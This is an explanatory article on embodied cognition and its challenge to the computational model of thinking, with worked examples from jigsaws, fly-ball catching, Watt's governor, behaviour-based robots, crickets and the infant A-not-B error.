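# Embodied cognition and the computer model of thinking

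## What is the computer model of thinking, and what do embodied theories say against it?

Embodied cognition is a family of theories in psychology, philosophy and neighbouring fields which hold that thinking depends, in more than a trivial way, on the body and its interactions with the world. The theories have no founder or agreed doctrine, but they all oppose the computer model of thinking. That model treats thinking as computation over inner representations, with perception as the input and action as the output. In this debate, a representation is an inner state that stands in for something and can be right or wrong about it, as a belief about where the keys are can be.

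The computer model took hold in the 1950s and 1960s, when researchers used it to explain how people learn a language, follow one voice among several, search their memory and solve logic problems. It was so successful that many cognitive scientists would happily equate thinking with computing and give little thought to alternatives, as Lawrence Shapiro and Shannon Spaulding note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*.

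The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* lists several forerunners of embodied theories, including the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that a conscious subject is inseparable from its body and its world, and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who traced children's intelligence back to their early sensing and moving. The American psychologist James Gibson contributed the idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that the surroundings offer to a given agent. Newen and Gallagher note in *4E Cognition* (2026) that a chair affords a person sitting and, if need be, standing on it, but not conversation.

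### Thinking as work on symbols

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the classic statement of the computer model in their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, the chief prize in computing. In that lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they defined symbols as physical patterns. Several symbols in some physical relation, such as one standing next to another, make up an expression. A physical symbol system holds a changing collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them.

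Newell and Simon defined two terms for how expressions connect with things. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out, which is how a computer follows a stored program. A symbol's shape does not determine what it designates, so the pairing is arbitrary.

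Newell and Simon then proposed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence, including people, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. "Sufficient" meant that any such system, if large enough, could be organised to have general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical hypothesis that might be false, and compared it to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells. From that short statement, biologists knew what kind of thing to look for, and they worked out the details later.

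The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro (2007), in *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme*, uses a calculator to explain how a process that responds only to the shapes of symbols can produce sensible thoughts. Given the shapes "2", "+" and "3", the calculator produces the shape "5". It doesn't understand numbers, but its rules fit what the shapes mean to the user, so the output makes sense. On the computer model, the nervous system processes the codes it receives from the sense organs in the same way.

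The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that these inner symbols have a grammar. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that the best psychological theories of the time all assumed an inner language, called Mentalese, and that this was good reason to believe in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* credits the book with reviving an idea that had been neglected for much of the century. In Mentalese, the thought that John loves Mary would be a string with separate parts for John, loving and Mary. Swapping the first and last parts would give the thought that Mary loves John. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor and his collaborators later developed this into a separate argument. They argued that people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, and that these are related in regular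 ways, as they would be if the mind built them from reusable parts.

The symbols of Mentalese are amodal, meaning their format is not tied to any sensory or movement system. They are like the English word "lake," which neither looks nor sounds like a lake and could be replaced by another word.

Any pattern of light on the retina could have come from infinitely many arrangements of surfaces, so the brain cannot work out what is there from the pattern alone. Computational researchers concluded that much of the work of seeing must happen inside the head, with the brain using background knowledge to infer the scene, as a walker who sees prints in the snow infers that a deer has passed.

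The computer model places thinking after perceiving and before acting, in what roboticists call a sense-think-act cycle. In *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, the philosopher Andy Clark (1998) called the general picture isolationism. In this picture, the world is a source of inputs and "an arena for outputs", and most problem-solving works on an inner model of the world. Clark added that no sensible cognitive scientist ever thought the body and world wholly irrelevant, but they got little attention. In David Marr's influential theory of vision, for instance, the visual system builds a detailed three-dimensional model of the scene, and the thinker can then consult the model and ignore the scene.

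Shapiro imagines a psychologist who, in a laboratory, feeds an animal's nervous system exactly the code it would have received while roaming a jungle. On the computer model, the animal's thinking would be the same in both places. If so, researchers lose nothing essential when they study reasoning outside the settings in which people ordinarily reason.

### One jigsaw, done twice

On the computer model, a person filling a gap in a jigsaw works out how the piece fits before the hand moves. Suppose the gap is in the bottom row and there is a loose piece that might fill it. The eyes deliver descriptions of the gap and the piece, written in an inner code. A simplified version of the code lists the piece's four sides, clockwise from the top, as tab, hole, tab, flat. The gap requires hole, tab, flat, tab, with the flat side at the bottom because that is the edge of the puzzle. A rule for a quarter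 turn clockwise moves the last item on the list to the front. Applying the rule once gives flat, tab, hole, tab. A second application gives tab, flat, tab, hole, and a third gives hole, tab, flat, tab, which matches the gap. The hand then picks up the piece, turns it, and presses it in.

On the computer model, the mind solves a jigsaw by working on descriptions it gets through the eyes, so a person who has seen the puzzle can continue without it. Dartnall (2005) describes a person who looks at a half-finished jigsaw, leaves the room, and then rotates one of the pieces entirely in the mind.

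Few people do jigsaws like this. Clark (1998) points out in *Being There* that players mix thinking with handling. They make a rough guess and then try the piece, often turning it in their fingers first because the guess is easier when piece and gap face the same way. In the toy version, a player who turns the piece and looks no longer has to apply a rule three times or hold a list in memory. Nor does the player need an exact description of each tab, since a piece that does not fit will jam. Players also arrange the pieces on the table. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh, in *The intelligent use of space*, observed puzzlers putting similar pieces together, which helps because people see fine differences more easily among things that are nearly alike.

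Kirsh and Maglio, who studied players of the video game Tetris, call an action pragmatic if it brings the player physically closer to the goal, such as turning a piece to put it in place. They call an action epistemic if it uncovers information that is hidden or hard to work out mentally, such as turning a piece to see whether it fits.

A defender of the computer model can accept every detail of this and reply that the player's hands improved the input, while the brain still computed the match. The embodied theorist answers that the hand movement did a job that, on the computer model, belongs to thinking, so an account that starts after perception and stops before action will leave out a step in how the player solved the problem. In much of the dispute, the two camps agree about the behaviour but disagree about which parts of it count as thinking.

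### Online and offline

The psychologist Margaret Wilson's 2002 distinction between online and offline thinking separates the player at the table from Dartnall's person outside the room. Thinking is online when the thinker keeps taking in perceptual information relevant to the task and keeps moving in ways that change the surroundings and affect the task. Her examples are driving, holding a conversation, and walking about a room while trying to imagine where the furniture should go. Thinking is offline when such input and output are absent, as when people plan, remember or daydream in a place unrelated to what they are thinking about.

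A commuter who plans a holiday on the morning train sees and hears a great deal, but the planning is offline because none of it is relevant to the holiday.

Some cases are hard to classify. A player who stares at a jigsaw without touching it has relevant input but no output, and Wilson's definition does not make clear whether this counts as situated cognition. People who count on their fingers or draw a diagram are acting on relevant things in front of them, but the fingers and marks stand for something else that may be far away. Wilson calls this symbolic off-loading. Other theorists doubt that there is a real line between situated cognition and other kinds.

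The words "online" and "offline" almost certainly come from computing and engineering, where a device is online while it is connected to the system it serves and offline while it runs or waits apart from it. Nobody seems to have recorded the borrowing. Wilson doesn't explain where she got the words, and neither does Clark, whose 1998 paper describes "off-line" reason as thought decoupled from the environment. His paper does contain one link to engineering. Chemical plants often have to act before feedback reaches the controls, so engineers add a circuit that predicts the feedback. Clark reports a conjecture by the philosopher Rick Grush that the brain has a similar circuit for reaching, and that this circuit can also run off-line in exactly the engineering sense, disconnected from the arm, when someone mentally rehearses a movement.

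Language researchers use "online" and "offline" in a different sense. An online measure follows comprehension as it happens, for example by recording eye movements from word to word, while an offline measure collects the result afterwards, for example by asking what the sentence meant. The two senses are easily confused. *Embodied Situated Cognition / On-line and off-line cognition*, on the website Embodiment Resources, ties online cognition both to the immediate surroundings and to speed, and illustrates the contrast with the sentence "The old man the boats". Most readers stumble, go back, and see that "man" is a verb. On that page, the slow second reading counts as offline, but by Wilson's definition it is not, because the sentence is still in front of the reader. Conversely, an eye-tracker can give an online measure of someone reading fluently about a harbour a thousand miles away, even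 though thinking about a distant place is offline in Wilson's sense. Here "online" and "offline" always have Wilson's sense unless they describe a measure.

### Nine claims against the computer model

Embodied theorists object to the computer model on philosophical and practical grounds. The philosophical objection goes back to John Searle and Stevan Harnad. If amodal symbols connect only with one another, and never with the senses or the world, it is hard to see how they come to mean anything. In *Grounded Cognition*, Barsalou (2026) describes this "grounding problem" as a main motivation for theories like his own. On the practical side, Shapiro notes that the model succeeded at tasks such as chess, which are already defined by symbols and rules, whereas robots built on the same principles could take days to plot a path across a busy room that a cockroach would cross easily.

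Neither complaint settles how much of the model must be abandoned, partly because computation includes more than manipulating symbols. A connectionist network consists of simple units that excite or inhibit one another through connections of varying strength. It computes in the sense that it turns input values into output values, but it doesn't need to contain symbols or stored rules. Someone could therefore give up Mentalese and still believe that the brain computes.

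So each embodied claim needs checking separately. Wilson found six in the literature, which authors often presented as one. Shapiro sorts the same literature into three hypotheses, which he calls conceptualization, replacement and constitution. The last column below gives the part of the computer model, if any, that each claim conflicts with.

| Claim | What it amounts to | What follows for offline thinking | Where it conflicts with the computer model |
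|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition is situated (Wilson) | Thinking goes on in a real setting and involves perception and action throughout. | The claim leaves offline thinking out. If it held of all thinking, there would be no offline thinking. | No conflict with computation or with amodal symbols. A computer can exchange signals with its surroundings as it runs. |
| Cognition is time-pressured (Wilson) | The need to respond in real time shapes how minds work. | Unhurried planning becomes the special case. | No direct conflict, though haste counts against large, detailed inner models. |
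| Thinkers off-load work onto the environment (Wilson) | They leave information in the world, or rearrange the world, to spare attention and memory. | Props can support thought about absent things, as tokens on a map stand for armies. | No conflict. The steps that remain in the head may still be symbolic. |
| The environment is part of the cognitive system (Wilson) | Mind, body and setting form one system, and researchers should study it whole. | Thinking without props is the work of a different system from thinking with them. | Not computation as such, since a computation can run partly on paper. It conflicts with the idea that thinking happens only in the head. |
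| Cognition is for action (Wilson) | Perception and memory exist to guide behaviour. | The memories and concepts that people use offline would contain patterns of possible action. | Amodal symbols, where theorists build concepts directly out of action patterns. |
| Offline cognition is body-based (Wilson) | Thought about absent things uses systems that evolved for perceiving and moving. | Offline thinking is real, and it re-uses the equipment of online thinking. | Amodal symbols only. |
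| Conceptualization (Shapiro) | The kind of body a creature has limits the concepts it can acquire. | The body leaves its mark on thought even when the thinker sits still. | Amodal symbols, where concepts consist of sensory and motor states. Not computation. |
| Replacement (Shapiro) | Researchers should give up symbol, representation and inference for other notions. | Offline thinking needs an explanation that does without inner stand-ins. | Computation as such, in the full version. Milder versions drop rules and keep representations. |
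| Constitution (Shapiro) | The body, and perhaps parts of the world, belong to the cognitive system and do more than influence it. | Thinking with a notebook reaches beyond the brain. Thinking without any such aid need not. | It depends on the supporting argument. One argument assumes computation, and another usually goes with replacement. |

Conceptualization, the idea that a creature's body shapes the concepts it can have, conflicts less with the computer model than it may seem to. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand unfamiliar things through metaphor, and that the chain of metaphors must end in basic concepts that come from moving a human body about. "Up" is one such concept, which humans have because they stand erect, and they use it to understand mood when they speak of high spirits or a sinking heart. Lakoff and Johnson suggested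 that a spherical creature living outside any gravitational field could not understand "up". They thought this refuted the computer model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds their grounds weak, because reasoning by metaphor applies the content of one concept to another, and computational theories are about how minds process content.

The claim that thinking uses amodal symbols is more open to challenge. Barsalou and others hold that concepts consist of perceptual symbols, which are traces of the sensory, motor and emotional states people were in when they encountered the thing itself. On this view, people think of an absent dog by re-using some of those states, a process these theorists call simulation. Concepts would then have the format of the senses, but the brain could still compute over these traces.

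Shapiro illustrates the general worry with an example from hearing. The distance between a person's ears and the density of the head between them affect how sounds arrive, and the auditory system uses both effects. Embodied theorists say that the system does not need to represent the distance, because the distance itself has the needed effect, just as a spring scale shows a weight without first representing how far its spring has compressed. Shapiro asks, on behalf of defenders of the computer model, why head density could not count as information that the auditory system encodes when it calculates where a sound came from. He thinks that unless embodied theorists have an answer, the computer model can accommodate many of their findings.

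### Moderate and radical theories

Embodied theories differ most deeply over inner representations. Moderate theories include them but ground them in the senses and movement, while radical theories explain cognition without them.

Barsalou and Clark are moderates. Barsalou points out that critics often equate representation with amodal symbols and so reject both. He counts a reactivated visual memory of a dog as a representation too, because it carries information about the animal's colour, size and habits. Clark expects that there are some inner models, but that they are sparse, partial and closely tied to action. He calls his position minimal Cartesianism.

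Clark places the philosopher Tim van Gelder's "post-Cartesian agent" on the radical side. This agent has beliefs and desires and acts for reasons, but contains no inner representations. The main argument for such an agent appeals to coupling, the continuous two-way influence between an agent and its surroundings. Two good ballroom dancers, for example, shape each other's steps at every moment. Proponents argue that it seems crude to describe this loop by saying that a state in one dancer stands for a state in the other. They prefer the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which two things are coupled when the equation for each contains a term for the other.

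Everyone in this dispute accepts, and Clark insists, that people think about their past, their possible futures and their absent friends. The dispute is about whether they do so using identifiable inner states whose function is to stand in for the absent things. Clark regards the claim that they do as an empirical hypothesis that could prove false. The hypothesis faces its hardest test, and has the most to offer, in what Clark and Josefa Toribio called representation-hungry problems, where the target is absent or gives off no simple signal that could guide behaviour directly. An example is working out how many windows a former home had.

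Newen and Gallagher draw a different distinction, between weak and strong embodiment, that is easy to confuse with this one. A mental ability is weakly embodied if it consists partly of activity in brain areas that normally serve sensing and moving, and strongly embodied if it consists partly of bodily features outside the brain. Their example of strong embodiment is the position of the eyes. Human eyes face forward, and their fields of view overlap by about 135 degrees, which gives people good depth perception across a wide field. A horse's eyes sit at the sides of its head, so it can see almost everything around it, but their fields of view overlap by only 65 to 80 degrees. A theorist could accept this account of eye position and still believe in inner representations.

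### Causes and constituents

The definition of strong embodiment uses the word "consists", as does much of the argument over constitution. A causal factor influences a process from outside, while a constitutive factor is part of the process. Shapiro and Spaulding illustrate the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make it rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone. In Newen and Gallagher's example, the motor is part of what makes something a car, whereas fuel only makes it go, since a car with an empty tank is still a car.

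The same distinction separates two views of thinking that predict much the same behaviour. On the embedded view, notebooks, diagrams and well-arranged kitchens help a process that takes place in the brain and body. On the extended view, they are sometimes parts of that process. Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers argued for the extended view with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook. Otto looks up the street when he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, while Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers held that something outside the head is cognitive if it plays a role that people would readily call cognitive if it were played inside the head. By this parity principle, the notebook is part of Otto's memory.

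The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied, first, that arguments from coupling are fallacious. A bowling ball's spin depends on its contact with the alley, but the alley does not spin. Likewise, a thinker may interact constantly with a sheet of paper without any thinking taking place in the paper. Defenders of constitution answer that they never claimed the paper thinks. No thinking takes place in a single neuron either, yet the neuron is part of a brain, and paper might be part of a thinking system in the same way. Adams and Aizawa also argued that notes on paper mean something only because people give them meaning, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. Clark answered that plenty of what goes on in a brain has no meaning of its own either, and the brain still counts as a thinking system.

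Robert Rupert, another philosopher, questions whether the extended view adds anything. An axe does not become part of the person who chops down a tree with it, and he thinks the more cautious hypothesis, that minds use tools, explains the same facts with fewer assumptions.

Shapiro objects that the parity principle conflicts with the aims of embodied theory. The principle works only if a mental state is whatever plays the right role, regardless of what it is made of. That assumption belongs to the computer model, on which the same program can run on different hardware. It allows Otto's notebook to count as part of his mind, but it also implies that a thinker's particular body doesn't matter, and embodied theorists had set out to show that it does.

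## How can perception and action solve a problem without an inner model of it?

A baseball outfielder stands about 75 metres from the batter and has to be under a fly ball when it comes down. On the computer model of thinking, this is a physics problem. The eyes take in the ball's early speed, direction and angle, an inner model of projectile motion turns these into a landing point, and the fielder runs there. Saxberg proposed a theory of this kind in 1987. But geometry also makes it possible for a fielder to reach the right place without predicting where it is.

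### The view from the landing point

Suppose the ball flies straight towards the fielder, and ignore the air. Let v be its horizontal speed, w its upward speed at the start, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Measured from the fielder's eye level, the ball's height after t seconds is wt − gt²/2. It comes back to eye level at time T = 2w/g, and substituting T into the first formula gives a neater one:

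height = (g/2) × t × (T − t)

Now take a fielder who already stands where the ball will come down. At time t the ball still has v(T − t) metres to travel along the ground. Its elevation angle, α, is the angle between the horizontal and the fielder's line of sight to the ball, and the tangent of that angle is height divided by distance:

tan α = (g/2) × t × (T − t) / v(T − t) = (g/2v) × t

The term T − t cancels, so for a person standing in the right place, the tangent rises at the constant rate g/(2v). *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) starts from the same relation but uses it for a different purpose.

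If the fielder stands d metres too deep, the distance becomes v(T − t) + d. The extra d hardly matters while the ball is far away but matters more as it approaches, so the tangent rises more and more slowly. If the fielder is d metres too close, the distance reaches zero too soon and the tangent shoots up. With v and w both 20 metres per second, the ball stays up for about 4.1 seconds and lands about 82 metres away. The tangents are as follows.

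| Time since the hit | At the landing point | Ten metres too deep | Ten metres too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2 seconds | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 3 seconds | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.37 |

The tangent is the height, in metres above eye level, at which the ball would appear on an upright pane of glass one metre in front of the fielder's eye. If the ball's image climbs the glass at a steady speed, the ball is coming to the fielder. If the image speeds up, the ball will go overhead, and if it slows down, the ball will drop in front.

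In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman published the observation that a fly ball's image climbs at a steady speed for a fielder on course to catch it. The control rule that follows is now called optical acceleration cancellation. The fielder runs forward when the image slows and backward when it speeds up, and settles on a running speed that keeps the climb steady. *Navigational strategy used to intercept fly balls under real-world conditions* (Wang, McBeath and Sugar, 2014) compares the result to watching an imaginary lift rise from home plate at constant speed.

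The table covers only people who stand still, so it does not show that the rule works for a runner. Suppose a runner keeps the tangent rising steadily throughout the flight. When the ball drops back to eye level, its height reaches zero, but the tangent, which is height divided by distance, is still well above zero. That can happen only if the distance has also shrunk to zero, so the ball and the runner are in the same place. This argument does not depend on g, v or the shape of the ball's path, so it also holds with wind and air resistance, provided the runner is fast enough to follow the rule.

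### Balls hit to the side

Chapman's rule covers running forward and back. For a ball hit to one side, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a different rule in 1995, the linear optical trajectory. The fielder runs so that the ball's image climbs in a straight slanting line against the background. This keeps the image's sideways motion in fixed proportion to its upward motion, so one rule governs running both sideways and forward or back. The rival account keeps Chapman's rule for running forward and back and adds a separate rule for running sideways, which is to hold the ball at a constant bearing. Sailors use the same principle to avoid collisions, since a ship that stays on a constant bearing as it approaches is on a collision course.

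Wang and colleagues defend the linear account. They had eleven people skilled at ball sports catch balls in a gymnasium while projectors filled a 25-metre wall behind the thrower with drifting dots. When the dots drifted the same way as the ball, the catchers ran more forward at first and then to the side. When the dots drifted the opposite way, they ran more to the side at first. The catchers apparently judged the ball's direction relative to the background while running, as the linear account requires.

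Wang and colleagues also cite evidence from people chasing toy helicopters. Nobody could use the physics of thrown objects to work out where a helicopter on a complex flight path will land. The linear rule still described the pursuit well, as long as the runners could start a new straight line after each sharp change of course.

Neither account requires the fielder to know where the ball will land, so which one is right matters little for the dispute with the computer model.

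### Do fielders also predict?

Fielders who predicted the landing point and fielders who followed an optical rule would mostly end up in the same place by similar paths. To tell these strategies apart, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren (2009) changed the ball's flight in virtual reality. Eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space 40 feet square, chasing computer-generated fly balls (Brown University, 2010). Some balls followed physically impossible trajectories. Such a ball should mislead a fielder who relies on an inner model of normal flight. On the linear account, a change in the ball's vertical motion should also alter how the fielder runs sideways. The researchers recorded the positions of each player's head and glove, and the movements fitted optical acceleration cancellation better than either the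 inner-model account or the linear one.

This is good evidence against the idea that fielders look once, calculate where the ball will land, and run there, but weaker evidence against the idea that they keep predicting and correcting the prediction. The same is true of an argument in a 2013 paper by Andrew Wilson and Sabrina Golonka. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* argues that a fielder who knew the landing point would run straight to it, so the fact that fielders usually run in curves rules out the computational strategy. (Andrew Wilson is not the Margaret Wilson who distinguished online from offline thinking.)

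Aguado and López-Moliner built a predictive model in which the simulated runner also follows a curved path. The runner estimates the flight time from the size of the ball, the strength of gravity (g) and what the eye receives. The ball's true size divided by its apparent size gives its distance. Distance multiplied by the speed at which the elevation angle is growing gives the ball's initial upward speed, and twice that speed divided by g gives the flight time. The runner keeps updating these estimates and uses them to set its speed. Aguado and López-Moliner note that under normal gravity the model's paths are almost indistinguishable from those of the optical rule, so Fink's experiment could not have distinguished between them.

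They therefore had eleven people in virtual reality run towards balls launched from 40 metres away under normal gravity or under gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker. Each ball vanished after 90 per cent of its flight, and the participants pressed a button when they thought it had come back to eye level. Under the optical rule, people running forward should have followed less bowed paths when gravity was stronger, but their paths were more bowed, as the predictive model implied. Adding adjustable parameters to the rule did not fix this mismatch. The predictive model fitted best when its value for gravity was a weighted average of about one-fifth Earth's gravity and four-fifths the simulated gravity. When gravity was stronger, people also expected the ball to arrive later than it would have, as they would if they partly relied on the gravity they were used to.

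These conditions favoured prediction. The ball was the size of a football, always started 40 metres away and always landed three metres from where the runner began. Its image at launch was nearly six times as wide as that of a baseball seen from 250 feet. The model estimates distance from apparent size, and Wilson and Golonka's main objection to such models is that the image in real baseball is too small for this. Aguado and López-Moliner also prefer the interpretation that gravity shapes the information reaching the eye without the brain having to represent gravity. Their result therefore counts against a rule that ignores gravity altogether, but it doesn't show that outfielders have an inner model of Newton's laws.

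The case for prediction is clearer when the ball disappears for longer. In *Catching What We Can't See* (Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti, 2012), 24 people used a mouse to intercept simulated fly balls. The balls stayed visible in one session and vanished between 0.75 and 1.25 seconds before landing in the other. Some balls changed course on the way down as if gravity had stopped or grown stronger. According to *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture*, people combined feedback with prediction when they could see the ball and relied mostly on prediction when they could not. Those who had never seen the altered trajectories made errors consistent with expecting normal gravity. Moving a mouse differs from running across a field, but it is hard to see how anyone could cancel the optical acceleration of a ball they cannot see.

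Willie Mays's catch in the 1954 World Series raises the same difficulty. Mays turned his back on the ball, ran to the centre-field fence and caught it over his shoulder. According to *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, Chodosh and colleagues took such catches as evidence that fielders look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. But the catch became famous because fielders rarely do this.

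Another gap is how fielders decide whether to run at all. Wilson and Golonka suggest that fielders see directly that a ball is out of reach, because its image keeps accelerating even when they run at full speed. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (2017), Postma, Smith and colleagues took into account how fast each fielder could run and accelerate, and concluded that the cancellation rule could not explain people's judgements of which balls they could catch.

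Nerves are also slow, and by the time the legs respond, the image has changed. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009), in *Catching fly balls*, pointed out that the studies supporting Chapman's rule had ignored this delay and the runner's acceleration. Many theorists think the brain must compensate for the delay with a model that predicts the near future. Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, shows that this isn't necessary, at least for reaching. In his simulations, an arm guided by visual information about time remained stable despite the delay, without an inner model.

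On balance, people can run to a fly ball by continuous visual control, and much of their running is consistent with this. They probably also use some prediction, especially near the end or when the ball is out of sight.

### The governor on a steam engine

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered an equally clear example of control without representation, taken from James Watt's steam engine. The engine's flywheel had to turn at a constant speed while the steam pressure and the load kept changing. Someone had to keep adjusting the throttle valve, and Watt needed a device to do it.

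Van Gelder first imagined how a modern programmer might design a governor for a steam engine. The device would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the required change in pressure and the valve setting that would produce it, move the valve, and start again. It would work on representations of speed and pressure, one step at a time, with each part passing its result to the next.

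Watt's governor has no such sequence. A spindle geared to the flywheel carries two hinged arms with a heavy ball at the end of each. When the flywheel turns faster, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms to the valve begins to close it. Less steam comes through, the flywheel slows, and the arms drop and open the valve again. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the engine's speed, n the gearing, l the length of the arms and r a friction term, then

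θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where θ′ is the speed at which the angle is changing and θ″ is its acceleration. The first term on the right is the outward fling of the spinning arms, the second is their weight pulling them down, and the third is friction. The engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms. Because the arms move the valve, their angle appears in turn in the equation for the engine, so the two are coupled in the sense used by dynamical theorists.

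If the speed holds steady, the arms settle at the angle θ where cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long and a spindle turning once a second, that angle is about 60 degrees. It rises to about 66 degrees if the spindle turns a tenth faster and falls to about 52 if it turns a tenth slower.

Van Gelder suggested that minds might be more like the governor than like a computer. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) sums this up in the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems. He presented this as an open empirical hypothesis, competing with the computational hypothesis for the role that Newell and Simon had claimed for physical symbol systems.

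An obvious objection is that the arms' angle seems to represent the engine's speed. Van Gelder replied that the angle matches the speed only when both are steady. While the engine is speeding up or slowing down, the arms and the flywheel keep affecting each other's motion, and he thought "represents" was too crude a word for that relation.

The philosopher William Bechtel disagreed. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), he distinguishes two senses of representation, the function of standing in for something outside the system and the format used to do so. Dynamical theorists had shown that the format need not be a string of symbols, but he argued that they had not eliminated the stand-ins. For example, the governor's arms stand in for the flywheel's speed, because they rise and fall with it, the linkage uses their angle to set the valve, and Watt put them there for that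 purpose. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel also disputes van Gelder's claim that the governor does not divide into parts with separate jobs.

In the 2015 blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)*, a psychologist who had praised van Gelder's argument for years wrote that Bechtel might be right on one point.

The arms even meet the requirement that a representation can be wrong. If the load suddenly drops and the flywheel races, the arms lag, and for a moment their angle matches the engine's earlier speed. But this is a limited kind of representation. If someone disconnects the spindle from the flywheel, the arms fall, and nothing in the governor can then represent a past speed or a possible future one. The governor shows that good control needs neither symbols nor a cycle of measuring and calculating, but it leaves open whether control can do without representations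 of every kind.

### Robots, crickets and legs

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had reached a similar view by building machines. In two 1991 papers, he attacked the older style of artificial intelligence, arguing that for simple intelligence, explicit models get in the way and it is better to "use the world as its own model" (Hoffmann, 2021, *Learning Body Models*).

Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensing to movement by itself. In an early robot called Allen, the bottom layer treated every nearby object detected by sonar as a push in the opposite direction, so the robot stood still in an empty space and backed away from anyone who approached. A second layer picked a new random heading every ten seconds or so and combined it with the pushes from the first, so the robot wandered without hitting things. A third layer looked for distant places and steered towards them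 by overriding the random headings. No layer built a map for the others to use, and the lower layers kept working when Brooks added the higher ones.

A later robot, Herbert, collected drink cans. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand had closed. The routine continued in the same way whether Herbert had found the can by searching or a person had placed it between the fingers. The can itself triggered the next step, so Brooks did not need to have the robot store "can now in hand" in a central memory.

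Wilson and Golonka describe small robots called Didabots that seem to tidy up. Maris and te Boekhorst gave them a single rule, to turn away from a detected obstacle, and switched off the front sensor. A robot that met a block head-on therefore pushed it along until it detected something at its side and turned, leaving the block behind. Several robots working together gathered scattered blocks into heaps, though the program contained no instruction to tidy. The heaps resulted from the rule and the gap between the working sensors, which was wide enough for a block to fit.

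Female crickets pose a harder problem, because a female has to find a male of her own species and prefers the loudest singer. One might suppose that she compares the songs she hears with a stored pattern and chooses the best. Wilson and Golonka explain how her body makes this unnecessary:

1. She has an eardrum on each front leg, and a tube connects the two. Sound from one side reaches the nearer eardrum directly and also through the tube, and the two signals arrive out of step in a way that strengthens the response on that side.
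2. Each eardrum drives nerve cells that control turning, and she turns towards the side where these cells are more active.
3. Activity in these cells dies away at a rate typical of the species, so sounds that repeat at one particular rate excite them most. The males' song has that rate.

A female cricket turns towards the loudest male of her own species, although she has no internal list of males or recording of the song. The roboticist Barbara Webb built robots that also lacked these, and they approached sounds much as crickets do. Their behaviour also led to a prediction about real crickets. If the start of each chirp drives the turning, a female should set off before she could have heard a whole song, and Hedwig and Webb found that real crickets do.

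In walking, the body does even more of the work. According to Wilson and Golonka, machines with no motors and no control program can reproduce the human gait, and its efficiency, if the builder arranges the segments and joints correctly. Gravity powers them down a gentle slope, and each leg swings forward like a pendulum. An account in which the brain computes the path of each step would credit the brain with work that the hips and knees do unaided. Unlike these machines, people also start, stop, climb stairs and recover from stumbles, and for that they need control.

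### Reaching for the wrong well

Researchers have also applied the dynamical approach to a mistake that psychologists had long explained by what infants know. An experimenter hides a toy in one of two wells, A, while a baby watches, and the baby reaches for it. After several rounds, the experimenter hides the toy in the other well, B, still in full view of the baby. After a short delay, infants under about a year old often reach for A again, around 70 to 80 per cent of the time in the standard version of the task. Piaget, who discovered this A-not-B error, connected it with the child's growing understanding that objects continue to exist out of sight. Later psychologists found that babies look longer when a toy turns up in the wrong place. Many concluded that the babies know where the toy is but cannot yet use that knowledge in reaching.

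Esther Thelen and colleagues proposed in 2001 that the error arises in planning a reach and involves no concept of an object. They modelled planning as a field, a strip of points that stand for directions in which the hand could move. Each point's activation changes from moment to moment. The wells are always in view, which raises activation a little at both, and hiding the toy in one raises it sharply there. Neighbouring points excite each other, while distant points suppress each other, so the two wells compete. Each reach leaves a trace that raises activation for the same direction the next time. When activation at one place passes a threshold, the hand goes there.

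This example, which uses invented numbers and leaves out the competition, shows how the error arises. Suppose several reaches to A have left a trace of strength 3 there. Hiding the toy at B adds activation of 8 there, which halves every second. A baby who reaches at once goes to B, since 8 is more than 3. After two seconds, the activation at B has fallen to 2, so the baby reaches to A. In the full model, older infants do better because activation at B can sustain itself through the delay.

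This account explains why so many small details affect the error, such as the length of the delay, the distance to the wells and how distinct their covers look. An error caused by a missing concept would not obviously depend on these. If the error comes from the history of reaching, infants should make it even when no toy is hidden, and Smith and colleagues confirmed this surprising prediction. Researchers later produced the error in two-year-olds by making the reaching task harder, and found similar biases in older children and adults.

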